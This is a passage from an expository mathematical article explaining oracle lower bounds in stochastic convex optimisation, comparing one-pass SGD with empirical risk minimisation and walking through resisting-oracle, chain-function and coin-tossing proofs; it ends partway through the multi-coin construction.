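# Oracle lower bounds in stochastic optimisation and what they say about learning from a fixed dataset

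## Learning from a sample: two kinds of risk and two kinds of method

Stochastic optimisation is the study of how to minimise a function observed only through random samples. Examples include choosing a delivery route before knowing the day's traffic and fitting a spam filter to old emails so that it works on new ones. Srebro and Tewari (2010), in *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning*, treat machine learning as a special case. They also note that people in optimisation mostly assume an unlimited supply of fresh samples and worry about computation, whereas people in statistical learning take the number of samples as given and ask what any method could achieve with them. The best-known limits on stochastic optimisation come from the optimisation tradition, in work by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin in the 1970s and 1980s. Other writers often quote them as limits on machine learning,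 where a program can usually reread the same stored data as many times as it needs.

### What the learner wants and what it can compute

Suppose a learner has n examples z₁, …, zₙ, all independent draws from one unknown distribution. It must choose a parameter vector w, a list of d numbers, from some allowed set. The loss f(w,z) is the penalty for using w on example z. In the spam filter, z is an email together with its correct label, w holds one weight per word, and the loss is large when the weighted sum of the words points to the wrong label. The learner wants a low population risk,

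F(w) = E[f(w,z)],

which is the expected loss on a new example. Since the distribution is unknown, so is F. What the learner can compute is the training risk on its sample S,

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w,zᵢ).

If someone fixes w before seeing the data, F_S(w) is an unbiased estimate of F(w), with an error that typically shrinks like 1/√n. This stops being true once w depends on S. For example, a filter that stores the n emails and looks up their labels has zero training loss but may be worthless on the next email. The generalisation gap is the difference between F(w) and F_S(w).

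Where the labels are noisy, even a perfect learner cannot bring the population risk down to zero. We therefore compare a vector w with the best vector in the allowed set, w⋆, and call the difference F(w) − F(w⋆) the excess risk of w. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives a reason for aiming at low excess risk rather than at w⋆ itself, which is that several vectors may be equally good, and then no amount of data singles one out. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to bring the excess risk below a target ε, regardless of computing time. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) uses a definition in which the learner must succeed with probability 1/2, which is enough for proving that some number of examples is too small.

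### Four properties of a loss

Guarantees need some restriction on f, and four properties come up constantly.

A function is convex if the straight line joining two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − w) is an example, a ramp that comes down to a flat floor. Convexity matters because it lets local information settle global questions. The tangent at any point u lies below the whole graph,

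f(v) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v − u) for every v,

so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

A function is G-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most G per unit of distance. The absolute loss |w − z| has a V-shaped graph whose sides have slopes −1 and 1, so G = 1. The loss has no gradient at the tip of the V, but any line through the tip with a slope between −1 and 1 never rises above the graph. Such a slope is called a subgradient, and the methods below use one where there is no gradient.

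In this field, a function is smooth if its slope changes at a bounded rate. The V is not smooth, because its slope jumps at the tip. The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which looks like the hinge with its corner rounded off, is smooth because its slope rises from −1 towards 0 at a rate that never exceeds 1/4.

Strong convexity puts a lower bound on a function's curvature. At any point v, an α-strongly convex function exceeds its tangent at u by at least (α/2)‖v − u‖². The parabola (w − z)²/2 satisfies this with α = 1. The hinge loss is not strongly convex because part of it is flat, and the logistic loss is not because its tail flattens out. A strongly convex function has only one minimiser, and any point with nearly the lowest value must lie near it.

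In the standard setting, stochastic convex optimisation, the allowed set is here a ball of radius R around the origin, and the loss for each z is assumed only to be convex and G-Lipschitz in w. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues stress in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* that these assumptions are weak. The losses on different examples need not be related, so z could be a label for any convex G-Lipschitz function. Support vector machines and logistic regression on bounded data fit the setting, but multi-layer neural networks do not, because their losses are not convex in the weights.

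### Stochastic approximation and sample average approximation

*Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009) compares two long-established methods for such a problem. One of them, stochastic approximation, goes back to *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951). In that paper, an experimenter sets a level x, observes a noisy response y whose average rises with x, and wants to find the level at which the average response equals a target α. After each observation, the experimenter changes x by a(α − y) and tries again. The step size a shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken. The sum of the step sizes diverges, so x can move as far as it needs to, while the sum of their squares stays finite, which damps the noise.

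Robbins and Monro had bioassay in mind as one application. Each subject has an unknown tolerance, and the experimenter chooses a dose and learns only whether the subject responded. To find the median tolerance, the rule lowers the dose by a/2 after a response and raises it by a/2 otherwise. Robbins and Monro proved that the doses converge to the median tolerance, but they did not claim that the method was efficient.

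Minimising a convex function is the same kind of search, because the minimum lies where the slope is zero. Replacing the noisy response with the gradient of the loss on one random example turns the rule into stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One-pass SGD runs as follows.

1. Start at w₁ = 0.
2. For t = 1, …, n, take example zₜ, compute a gradient or subgradient gₜ of f(·,zₜ) at wₜ, and set wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − ηgₜ), where η is the step size and Π returns the nearest point of the ball.
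3. Output the average w̄ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n.

With the hinge loss, the second line takes little computation. If the spam filter already classifies the email correctly with enough margin, the program leaves w unchanged. Otherwise, it adds η times the word counts to w or subtracts them, depending on the label. Either way, it then discards the email.

Sample average approximation replaces the unknown F by the known F_S. Machine learning has its own name for this, empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

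1. Collect z₁, …, zₙ and form F_S.
2. Output a vector ŵ in the ball at which F_S is smallest.

As Nemirovski and colleagues remark, ERM "is not an algorithm". It specifies what to output, but not how to find the minimum or which minimiser to choose if there are several. In practice one settles for an ε-approximate ERM, a vector whose training risk is within ε of the lowest. SGD can find one if it draws a stored example at random, with replacement, at each step and runs for enough steps. Used this way, SGD is a way to carry out ERM, which is a different procedure from a single pass over fresh examples even though the update looks the same.

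### The guarantee for a single pass

The proof for one-pass SGD is short; Koren, in *Beyond Online-to-Batch*, fits it on a slide. It follows the squared distance from wₜ to w⋆, the same quantity that Robbins and Monro tracked. Projecting onto the ball cannot increase the distance to a point inside the ball, so

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w⋆) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Since ‖gₜ‖ ≤ G, rearranging gives

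gₜ·(wₜ − w⋆) ≤ (‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

Now sum over t and divide by n. The squared distances cancel in pairs, except for the initial one, which is at most R², and the final one, which enters with a minus sign. What remains is

(1/n) Σₜ gₜ·(wₜ − w⋆) ≤ R²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2.

The argument so far uses no probability. The inequality holds for any sequence of examples, even one with repeats or one chosen by an adversary.

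The independence of the examples enters when one takes expectations. The vector wₜ depends only on z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, and zₜ is independent of those. Given wₜ, then, the gradient gₜ is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, E[gₜ | wₜ] = ∇F(wₜ), and the tangent inequality yields

E[gₜ·(wₜ − w⋆)] = E[∇F(wₜ)·(wₜ − w⋆)] ≥ E[F(wₜ) − F(w⋆)].

By convexity again, the risk at the average w̄ is no greater than the average of the risks F(wₜ). Hence

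E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ R²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2,

and the choice η = R/(G√n) makes the two terms equal and the bound RG/√n.

With R = G = 1 and n = 10,000, the step size is 0.01 and the expected excess risk is at most 0.01. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters d. Nemirovski and Yudin's lower bound implies that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

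The guarantee also weakens only moderately when the step is badly chosen. A step three times too long raises it from 0.01 to about 0.017. Nemirovski and colleagues contrast this with the classical steps, proportional to 1/t, which work well only if one knows the curvature. Their example is minimising x²/10 from x = 1 with steps of 1/t and no noise. After a billion steps, x is still more than 0.012 from the minimum at 0, whereas steps of 5/t reach it in one move.

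The proof fails if SGD returns to z₁ after the first pass. By then w depends on z₁, so the gradient on z₁ is no longer an unbiased estimate of ∇F(w) and the step that takes expectations is invalid. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, place the breakdown immediately after the first pass. If the algorithm instead draws stored examples at random with replacement, the same proof bounds the training risk F_S. Given the dataset and the current w, the expected gradient is ∇F_S(w), so T steps bring the training risk within RG/√T of its minimum, and T can be arbitrarily large. A guarantee for F requires a further argument.

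### How the argument for ERM differs

The usual further argument is uniform convergence, which means that F_S is close to F at every allowed w at once. Split the excess risk of ŵ into three parts:

F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) = [F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w⋆)] + [F_S(w⋆) − F(w⋆)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because ŵ minimises F_S. Each of the other two is at most the largest difference between F and F_S anywhere in the ball, so the excess risk is at most twice that difference. This holds even though ŵ depends on the data, because the bound covers all vectors in the ball simultaneously.

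For linear predictors, where the loss depends on w only through a weighted sum of bounded features, the largest difference is of order RG/√n in any dimension, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recall. ERM then matches one-pass SGD up to a constant. Chewi states the rate for all Lipschitz losses on a ball, which is too broad because the rate depends on the linear structure.

The proof for ERM depends on F_S throughout, while the proof for SGD doesn't use it. They also differ in what they count. Srebro's *Learning and Optimization* gives the formula RG/√k for several tasks, where k is the number of gradient evaluations for plain optimisation and the number of examples for statistical learning. In one-pass SGD the two numbers are the same, so readers can easily mistake a statement about one for a statement about the other.

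The single pass takes much less computing time than the simplest way of carrying out ERM. By Chewi's count, gradient descent on the whole training risk takes about n iterations to reach an accuracy of RG/√n, and each iteration reads all n examples. For n = 10,000, gradient descent therefore computes about 100 million single-example gradients, while the single pass computes 10,000.

### A case where the two methods agree

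Let w and z be single numbers and take f(w,z) = (w − z)²/2. The gradient is w − z. Run SGD without projection, with step size 1/t at step t, and output the last point instead of the average:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (wₜ − zₜ)/t = (1 − 1/t)wₜ + zₜ/t.

This is the formula for updating a running mean. The first step moves to z₁ from any starting point, and after t steps wₜ₊₁ is the mean of z₁, …, zₜ. For the examples 4, 8 and 3, starting from 0, the steps give 4, 6 and 5. ERM also returns 5, because it sets the derivative of the training risk, which is w minus the sample mean, to zero.

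Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of z. In this example the population risk is (w − μ)²/2 + σ²/2, which is smallest at w = μ, and the expected excess risk of the sample mean is σ²/(2n). With σ = 1 and n = 10,000 that is 0.00005, far below the 0.01 of the general guarantee. The parabola is strongly convex, and for strongly convex losses the excess risk of both methods falls at the rate 1/n. Even in this simple case, the training risk at the sample mean is on average lower than the population risk there, by σ²/n.

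The exact agreement depends on the 1/t step size, but a similar result holds for longer steps. Chewi analyses SGD with averaging and step size t^(−γ), for some γ between 1/2 and 1, when estimating a Gaussian mean in any number of dimensions. When multiplied by √n, the errors of the averaged point and the sample mean have the same limiting distribution.

With the loss |w − z|, the two methods no longer agree. ERM returns the sample median, which is 4 for the examples 4, 8 and 3. SGD with step 1/t moves up or down by 1/t, depending on which side the example falls (this is the bioassay rule for the median tolerance). Starting from 0, it reaches 1, then 1.5, then about 1.83. With enough examples both converge to the median of the distribution, and in one dimension the difference matters little. On other problems it matters more, and neither method is always better. Srebro and Tewari report that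 in practice ERM tends to predict better than a single pass of SGD over the same data, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed convex problems on which SGD succeeds and ERM can fail outright.

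## The oracle model of Nemirovski and Yudin

The guarantee RG/√n applies to one method, and its proof follows that method step by step. A lower bound must hold for every method, including those not yet invented, so it needs a definition of what a method may do. Nemirovski and Yudin defined a method by how it gathers information about the function, and measured its complexity by the number of queries it makes.

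### Why they counted queries

Complexity theory usually counts the operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2011), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, recount that Nemirovski and Yudin saw a problem with applying this approach to convex optimisation, because the input would be a convex function of real variables and no finite string of symbols can describe an arbitrary one. Nemirovski and Yudin therefore let the algorithm learn about the function only through an oracle, a device that answers queries about it, and counted the queries.

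The number of queries matters in practice because most methods for large problems get their information through queries. Guzmán and Nemirovski (2013) observe in *On Lower Complexity Bounds for Large-Scale Smooth Convex Optimization* that all known first-order methods, which use only values and gradients, get information about the problem only from what they compute at the points they visit. Each computation takes time, so a lower bound on queries also limits how fast these methods can be.

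The algorithm's design can depend on the allowed set and on a class of functions, for example all convex G-Lipschitz functions on the ball, but not on which function in the class it has to minimise. *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010) describes the exchange between algorithm and oracle as follows.

1. Nature picks a function F from the class and reveals it to the oracle, but not to the algorithm.
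2. In round t, the algorithm computes a query point wₜ from all earlier points and answers. The oracle replies with an answer yₜ about F at wₜ, and the algorithm pays for one query.
3. After T rounds, the algorithm computes its output ŵ from everything it has received.

One-pass SGD fits this description, although its rule for the next point needs only the current point and the latest gradient. In his lecture notes *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, Nemirovski (1994) lets a method's rules be arbitrary functions of the past answers and does not require that a computer could evaluate them in finitely many steps.

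The oracle model does not count the computation done between oracle calls, which can be substantial. Loginov, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Convex Optimization with Mismatched Geometry*, count only oracle calls and propose a method that solves many linear programs between calls. In their experiments, it needs fewer calls than standard methods for a given accuracy, but much more computation per call.

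### The minimax error

For a class of functions and a number of queries T, the minimax error is

ε⋆(T) = inf_A sup_F E[F(ŵ) − F(w⋆)],

where A runs over all algorithms that make T queries, F runs over the class, and w⋆ minimises F over the allowed set. Reading from the inside outwards, take an algorithm and a function, and average the error over the noise in the oracle's answers. Then keep the algorithm and look for the function on which this average is largest. Finally, choose the algorithm for which the largest average is smallest. In short, it is the expected error of the best method on the function that is worst for it.

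The oracle complexity for a target error ε is the smallest number of queries T for which ε⋆(T) is at most ε. For instance, if ε⋆(T) is RG/√T, the oracle complexity is (RG/ε)².

Four features of this set-up will matter when we compare it with learning from stored data.

- Each query brings fresh noise, independent of all earlier noise. An algorithm that asks about the same point twice generally gets two different answers, and it cannot ask how the loss on an earlier example behaves at a new point.
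- The worst function may depend on T. A function that is hard for 100 queries may be easy for 10,000, and the bound for 10,000 then rests on a different function.
- Whoever proves the bound may also choose the oracle. Agarwal and colleagues require only that the answers are unbiased and that the gradients have a bounded second moment, and their bounds apply to the worst oracle of this kind. Raginsky and Rakhlin call the noise models in Nemirovski and Yudin's own proofs "fairly contrived" and unlikely to occur in practice.
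- Memory and arithmetic cost nothing. This makes a lower bound stronger, because it then covers algorithms with unlimited storage and computing time.

### Exact, noisy and global oracles

How much an algorithm can learn from a query depends on the oracle. *The Complexity of Making the Gradient Small in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and colleagues, 2019) defines three oracles.

The exact first-order oracle returns F(w) and ∇F(w) without noise, with a subgradient in place of the gradient where F is not differentiable. A learner has no such oracle for the population risk.

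The noisy first-order oracle draws a fresh example z from the distribution at every query and returns f(w,z) and ∇f(w,z). On average these equal F(w) and ∇F(w). Foster and colleagues also assume that the variance of the gradient is at most σ². One-pass SGD uses this oracle with one example per query, so T = n.

The global oracle also draws a fresh z, but it returns the whole function f(·,z), whatever the query point, so the algorithm can evaluate that loss anywhere. Receiving f(·,z) amounts to receiving the example z, so the number of queries equals the number of examples. Foster and colleagues therefore use "global stochastic complexity" and "sample complexity" as synonyms.

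For the spam filter, the global oracle returns a labelled email. The noisy first-order oracle takes a weight vector and returns only the loss and its slope on a new email. With the hinge loss, a non-zero slope reveals the email's word counts and label, but a zero slope shows only that the filter classified the email correctly with enough margin.

The first two oracles are normally local. An oracle is local if, whenever two functions F and F′ in the class coincide in some neighbourhood of w, it gives the same answer at w for both, or answers with the same distribution if they are random. Raginsky and Rakhlin impose this condition to exclude oracles that reveal too much about the function. Their extreme example is an oracle that answers any query with a full description of F. The algorithm then needs only one query, because the model does not limit computation.

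Locality also prevents an oracle from revealing which function it holds through its choice of subgradient at a corner, where there is more than one. Guzmán and Nemirovski therefore point out that a first-order oracle is not automatically local, and they require the choice to depend only on the function near w.

The global oracle is not local, because f(·,z) carries information about points far from w. The problem is still nontrivial, since the oracle reveals one random loss rather than the average F. Agarwal and colleagues remark that their lower bounds hold even for an oracle that returns a whole random function.

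### A lower bound without noise

Take the exact first-order oracle, the unit ball and the class of convex 1-Lipschitz functions, and suppose that T is less than d. For every deterministic algorithm, the worst-case error after T queries is at least 1/√(T+1). The proof uses functions built from a maximum of coordinates, the simplest of which is

F(w) = max(w₁, …, w_{T+1}).

F is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and 1-Lipschitz because each of them has a gradient of length 1. Its minimum over the unit ball is −1/√(T+1), reached when all T+1 coordinates equal that value, because the coordinates of a point in the ball cannot all be lower.

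A gradient of F identifies only one coordinate with the largest value. Suppose a method starts at 0 and moves only along gradients it has received, as gradient descent does. Each answer lets it change at most one new coordinate, so after T answers at least one of the T+1 coordinates is still 0. F is then at least 0, and the error is at least 1/√(T+1). In *Lecture 1*, Nesterov (2012) uses a version of this function with a small quadratic term added.

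An arbitrary method is harder to defeat, because it could simply guess the minimiser and output −1/√(T+1) in every coordinate. Nemirovski's proof therefore gives each coordinate an unknown sign sᵢ, equal to 1 or −1, and a tiny offset cᵢ:

F(w) = max over i ≤ T+1 of (sᵢwᵢ + cᵢ).

The proof uses a resisting oracle, which fixes the signs one at a time in response to the queries. In Nesterov's words, "The bad problem is created after the method stops." The construction uses a small δ > 0 and proceeds as follows.

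1. When the query wₜ arrives, look at the coordinates that have no sign yet, and pick the one whose entry in wₜ is largest in absolute value. Give it the sign of that entry, or a plus if the entry is 0.
2. Set its offset to δ/2ᵗ. All coordinates that still lack a sign will get offsets of at most δ/2ᵗ⁺¹.
3. Reply with the value and a subgradient, at wₜ, of the maximum of the terms fixed so far.
4. When the algorithm outputs ŵ, give the one remaining coordinate the sign of its entry in ŵ and the offset δ/2ᵀ⁺¹.

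These answers are all correct for the finished function F. At wₜ, the term fixed in round t is larger than every later term by at least δ/2ᵗ⁺¹, whatever signs the later terms receive. The later terms therefore don't affect the maximum near wₜ, and F is the same there as the function used to answer in round t. By locality, an ordinary oracle that had F from the start would have given the same answers. Since the algorithm is deterministic, it would have made the same queries and produced the same ŵ on this fixed function.

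The last term is positive at ŵ because its sign matches, so F(ŵ) > 0. The point with entries −sᵢ/√(T+1) in the first T+1 coordinates and 0 elsewhere lies in the unit ball, and every term there is at most −1/√(T+1) + δ/2. The error at ŵ therefore exceeds 1/√(T+1) − δ/2, and since δ can be as small as we like, the bound follows.

Suppose there are three coordinates and the algorithm has two queries. It first queries (0, 0, 0) and receives a value close to 0 and the slope (1, 0, 0). The algorithm then queries (−0.5, 0, 0), where the value is still close to 0 and the slope is (0, 1, 0). It outputs (−0.5, −0.5, 0). The third coordinate now gets a plus sign, so F is still close to 0 at the output, while its minimum is about −0.58.

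For a ball of radius R and G-Lipschitz functions, the lower bound becomes RG/√(T+1). The proof for one-pass SGD also works with exact gradients and gives an upper bound of RG/√T, so the two bounds agree almost exactly, and neither depends on noise. The rate is 1/√T for these functions because a single gradient reveals so little of F. Anyone who could see the formula for F could read off the minimiser immediately.

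Randomising the algorithm does not help it much, but the lower bound needs a different proof. The resisting oracle adapts F to the queries, and if the queries are random, there may be no single F that fits them all. Loginov and colleagues draw the function at random before the first query. They hide a random set of 2T coordinates among at least 16T and let F be G times the largest coordinate in the hidden set. Each answer reveals at most one new member of the set, so after T queries at least half the set is still unknown. The output cannot be low enough on all the unknown members without also being low on many irrelevant coordinates, and no point in the ball can be low enough on that many. The expected error is therefore at least RG/(2√(2T)), about a third of the deterministic bound.

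According to *Lower Bound for Randomized First Order Convex Optimization* (2017), Nemirovski and Yudin had already established matching upper and lower bounds of order (RG/ε)² queries for both deterministic and randomised algorithms. *No quantum speedup over gradient descent for non-smooth convex optimization* (2020) shows that a family of functions in dimension of order (RG/ε)² is enough to prove the lower bound for randomised algorithms.

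### When queries outnumber dimensions

The condition T < d is essential. In one dimension, the sign of the slope shows which side the minimum is on, so bisection halves the interval with every query. For a 1-Lipschitz function on [−1, 1], eleven queries are enough to achieve an error of 0.001, whereas the formula (RG/ε)² gives a million.

Nemirovski describes a similar method for higher dimensions. The algorithm keeps a region that contains the minimiser and queries the region's centre of gravity. The subgradient there defines a plane through the centre, and the minimiser cannot lie on the side where the function rises. Grünbaum proved that each side of such a plane holds at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the region's volume, so every query removes at least that much. Shrinking the volume to a fraction εᵈ of its original size is enough to bring the error down to a fraction ε of the function's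 range, and this takes about 2.2·d·ln(1/ε) queries.

The hard function for 100 queries has only 101 coordinates. With d = 101, this method reduces the error to less than a thousandth of the function's range in about 1,500 queries. A lower bound of order 1/√T for 1,500 queries therefore needs a different function, with more than 1,500 coordinates. Guzmán and Nemirovski distinguish the same two regimes. The error falls slowly and hardly depends on the dimension while T is at most d, then falls exponentially in T/d once T is much larger than d.

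The lower bound also depends on the shape of the allowed set. Suppose that the absolute values of the coordinates may add up to at most R, as in some methods for finding sparse solutions. Then T+1 equal coordinates can go no lower than −R/(T+1), and the coordinate maximum gives a lower bound of RG/(T+1) instead of RG/√(T+1). Loginov and colleagues showed that this smaller error is attainable up to logarithmic factors, so the familiar 1/√T rate is specific to the Euclidean ball in high dimension.

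### Smooth functions

If the slope of F changes at a rate of at most L, the noiseless minimax error on the Euclidean ball in high dimension is of order LR²/T², much smaller than for functions with corners.

Guzmán and Nemirovski derive lower bounds of this kind by rounding off the corners of the coordinate maximum. The rounding is local: the new function near a point depends only on the old one near that point, so the resisting oracle still works. On the unit ball, the error before rounding is about 1/√T. To keep unseen coordinates hidden, successive offsets must differ by more than the width of the rounding, but T such differences must add up to no more than a fraction of 1/√T. This limits the width to about 1/T^(3/2). The slope turns by a fixed amount over that width, so it changes at a rate of about T^(3/2). Multiplying the function by L/T^(3/2) reduces this rate to L, and the error becomes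 L/T^(3/2) · 1/√T = L/T².

Nesterov gets the same rate from a quadratic that links the coordinates in a chain,

F(w) = ½[w₁² + (w₁ − w₂)² + … + (w_{k−1} − w_k)² + w_k²] − w₁.

At 0, only the first coordinate has a non-zero slope. Once w₁ has moved, the slope in the second coordinate becomes non-zero, and once w₂ has moved, so does the slope in the third. A method that starts at 0 and moves along the gradients it has seen can therefore make at most T coordinates non-zero in T queries, while the minimiser's entries decline evenly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 along the whole chain. With k = 2T+1, the error is at least about 3LR²/(32T²), where R is the distance from 0 to the minimiser.

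Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent attains this rate, whereas the error of plain gradient descent falls like LR²/T, which Nesterov describes as far from the lower bound. The accelerated method keeps two points, the current iterate and the minimiser of a simple model built from all the gradients so far. It computes the next gradient at a weighted average of the two, takes a step from there to get the new iterate, and updates the model. If LR²/ε is 10,000, gradient descent needs on the order of 10,000 queries and the accelerated method on the order of 100.

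Chains remain a standard tool. *Descending Everest, Part I* (Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues, 2026) studies functions whose curvature may grow with the slope, up to L₀ + L₁‖∇F‖. It uses a chain to prove that every deterministic first-order method needs about √(L₀R²/ε) + L₁R queries, and it gives a method that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the classical one for smooth functions, and the second is the number of extra queries needed to get through the steep region.

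### What noise adds

The hard functions so far need many dimensions. Noise can make even a one-dimensional problem expensive, as an example from Raginsky and Rakhlin shows. Let the unknown function be

F(w) = (w − θ)²/2

for some θ between 0 and 1, with w in the same interval. The algorithm knows this formula but not θ. With the exact oracle, it asks about w = 0 and receives the value θ²/2 and the slope −θ. It changes the sign of the slope and outputs θ, with no error at all.

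Suppose the oracle adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the value and to the slope. The slope it reports at w is then w − θ + Z, where Z is the noise. The algorithm knows w and can subtract it, which leaves a measurement of θ with an error of variance σ², whatever w is. Averaging T such measurements is equivalent to taking the sample mean of T examples under the squared loss, so the expected error is again σ²/(2T). Reaching an expected error of ε therefore takes σ²/(2ε) queries, or 100 if σ = 1 and ε = 0.005.

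The noisy function values also carry some information about θ. But a function value changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in θ, while the slope always changes by exactly 1, so the function values can at most double the information, and the number of queries needed stays of the same order. Raginsky and Rakhlin prove that every algorithm needs at least order σ²/ε queries, using an information-theoretic argument about telling two nearby values of θ apart. SGD attains this order.

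In this problem, a query to the noisy oracle gives about as much information as an independent example, and the algorithm gains nothing from choosing where to query.

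## How coin tossing proves the lower bound

When the unknown function is a parabola, the algorithm has to estimate a number from noisy measurements. Finding out which way a coin is biased is an even simpler problem, and it is enough to prove the 1/√T bound for Lipschitz functions. Raginsky and Rakhlin trace the coin argument in one dimension to Alexander Shapiro and Nemirovski. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to many coins.

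### One coin

Let z be the result of tossing a coin with +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The probability of +1 is ½ + sδ. The algorithm knows the small number δ but not the sign s, which is either 1 or −1. The loss is f(w,z) = −zw, for w between −1 and 1. Since z averages 2sδ, the population risk is

F(w) = −2sδw,

a straight line whose lowest value is −2δ, at w = s. If w has the wrong sign or is 0, then F(w) is at least 0 and the excess risk is at least 2δ.

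A query at w returns the value −zw and the slope −z for a new toss z. The slope reveals the toss whatever w is, so T queries give the algorithm T tosses. The lower bound therefore depends on how many tosses the algorithm needs to find s.

Take δ = 0.01, so that the two possible probabilities of +1 are 0.51 and 0.49. Each +1 multiplies the odds on s = 1 by 0.51/0.49, about 1.04, and each −1 divides them by the same factor. The two results are almost equally frequent, so these steps nearly cancel. The logarithm of the odds on the true sign rises on average by only

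2δ · log((½ + δ)/(½ − δ))

per toss, which is 0.0008 here. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins, a standard measure of how quickly data tell two distributions apart. It adds up over independent tosses. For small δ it is close to 8δ², and Agarwal and colleagues bound it by 16δ² for every δ up to 1/4. Halving the bias therefore leaves only about a quarter of the evidence in each toss.

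To get from evidence to a probability of error, one can use an inequality that Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, presents as a simple form of a method due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. If D is the divergence between two distributions, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). For T tosses, D is at most 16Tδ², so the probability of a positive output differs by at most √(8Tδ²) between the two coins. For at least one of them, the algorithm gets the sign wrong with probability at least

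½(1 − √(8Tδ²)).

Agarwal and colleagues omit the factor ½ from this bound. This must be a mistake, because a blind guess is wrong only half the time, but it affects only the constants in their results.

With δ = 0.01 and 312 tosses, the bound is 1/4, so every algorithm has an expected excess risk of at least 0.005 on at least one of the two coins. The obvious method, going by the majority of the tosses, needs about 1/δ² = 10,000 tosses to reduce its error rate to 2 per cent.

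For a lower bound at every T, let the bias shrink as T grows. With δ = 1/√(32T), the probability of a wrong sign is at least 1/4, and the expected excess risk is at least

¼ · 2δ ≈ 0.088/√T.

Since R and G are both 1, the guarantee for one-pass SGD on this problem is 1/√T, about 11 times the lower bound. Reaching an expected error of 0.001 takes at least 7,800 queries, whereas bisection with exact slopes reached that accuracy in eleven. The proof also covers randomised algorithms unchanged, because the coin is fixed before the first query.

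The coin that proves the bound depends on the number of tosses, T, because any fixed coin becomes easy with enough tosses. For T = 10,000, the coin has a bias of about 0.0018. With a coin fixed at δ = 0.01, the majority of 100,000 tosses is wrong less than once in a billion times.

### From one coin to many

The same argument works in a Euclidean ball of any dimension, with the first coordinate playing the role of w, and gives the right rate. On other sets the resulting lower bound can be too weak. For example, the corners of the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ are at distance √d from the centre, so if the gradients have length at most G, the guarantee for SGD is G√(d/T), while one coin gives a lower bound of only a constant times G/√T. Agarwal and colleagues close this gap by using a coin for each coordinate.

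Let s = (s₁, …, s_d) now be a list of unknown signs, that is, a corner of a hypercube. On a cube whose coordinates run from −½ to ½, the corner s defines the function

g_s(w) = (c/d) Σᵢ [(½ + sᵢδ)|wᵢ + ½| + (½ − sᵢδ)|wᵢ − ½|],

where c is a scale to choose later. Inside the cube the absolute values simplify and leave

g_s(w) = c/2 + (2cδ/d) Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ,

which is the one-coin risk again, once for each coordinate and with the sign reversed. The minimum is c/2 − cδ, at w = −s/2. The absolute values matter only outside the cube, where they make the function rise, so the minimiser stays where it is if the allowed set is larger.

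Two corners that differ in a single coordinate give functions so similar that one output can be nearly optimal for both. The proof therefore uses only a set of corners in which any two differ in at least d/4 coordinates. A classical result shows that such a set can have at least (2/√e)^(d/2) corners (about 1.1ᵈ), which is more than 15,000 for d = 100.

### Why a good optimiser identifies the corner

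The usual distances between functions are of little use here, because two functions can be far apart and still have the same minimiser, like w² and 5w². Agarwal and colleagues instead define the discrepancy

ρ(f,g) = min_w [f(w) + g(w)] − min_w f(w) − min_w g(w).

The discrepancy between two functions is the smallest total excess over their minima that a single point can have. It is zero exactly when the functions share a minimiser. The two one-coin risks, −2δw and 2δw, sum to zero everywhere and each have a minimum of −2δ, so their discrepancy is 4δ.

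For two corners s and s′, the coordinates where they agree contribute nothing, because the same value of wᵢ minimises both functions' terms in that coordinate. Where they disagree, the slopes cancel and each coordinate contributes 2cδ/d. Since at least d/4 coordinates disagree, the discrepancy between any two functions in the selection is at least ψ = cδ/2.

If an output ŵ has an excess of at most ψ/3 on one function in the selection, its excess on every other function in the selection is at least 2ψ/3. Anyone who knows the selection can therefore use ŵ to identify the only function with an excess that low and name its corner.

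Suppose a method's expected excess is at most ψ/9 on every function in the selection. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches three times its mean at most a third of the time. The excess is therefore below ψ/3 with probability at least 2/3, and the method's output identifies the right corner at least that often. The rest of the proof shows that identifying the corner takes many queries.

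### Two oracles and what they reveal

Each coordinate i has a coin that gives bᵢ = 1 with probability ½ + sᵢδ and bᵢ = 0 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues build two oracles from these coins.

- Oracle A picks one coordinate i at random, tosses its coin, and returns the value and a subgradient at w of c|wᵢ + ½| if bᵢ = 1, or of c|wᵢ − ½| if bᵢ = 0.
- Oracle B tosses all d coins, chooses one of the two absolute values for each coordinate in the same way, and returns the value and a subgradient of their average over the coordinates, times c.

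Both are unbiased for g_s. Oracle A reveals at most one toss per query, and Oracle B at most d.

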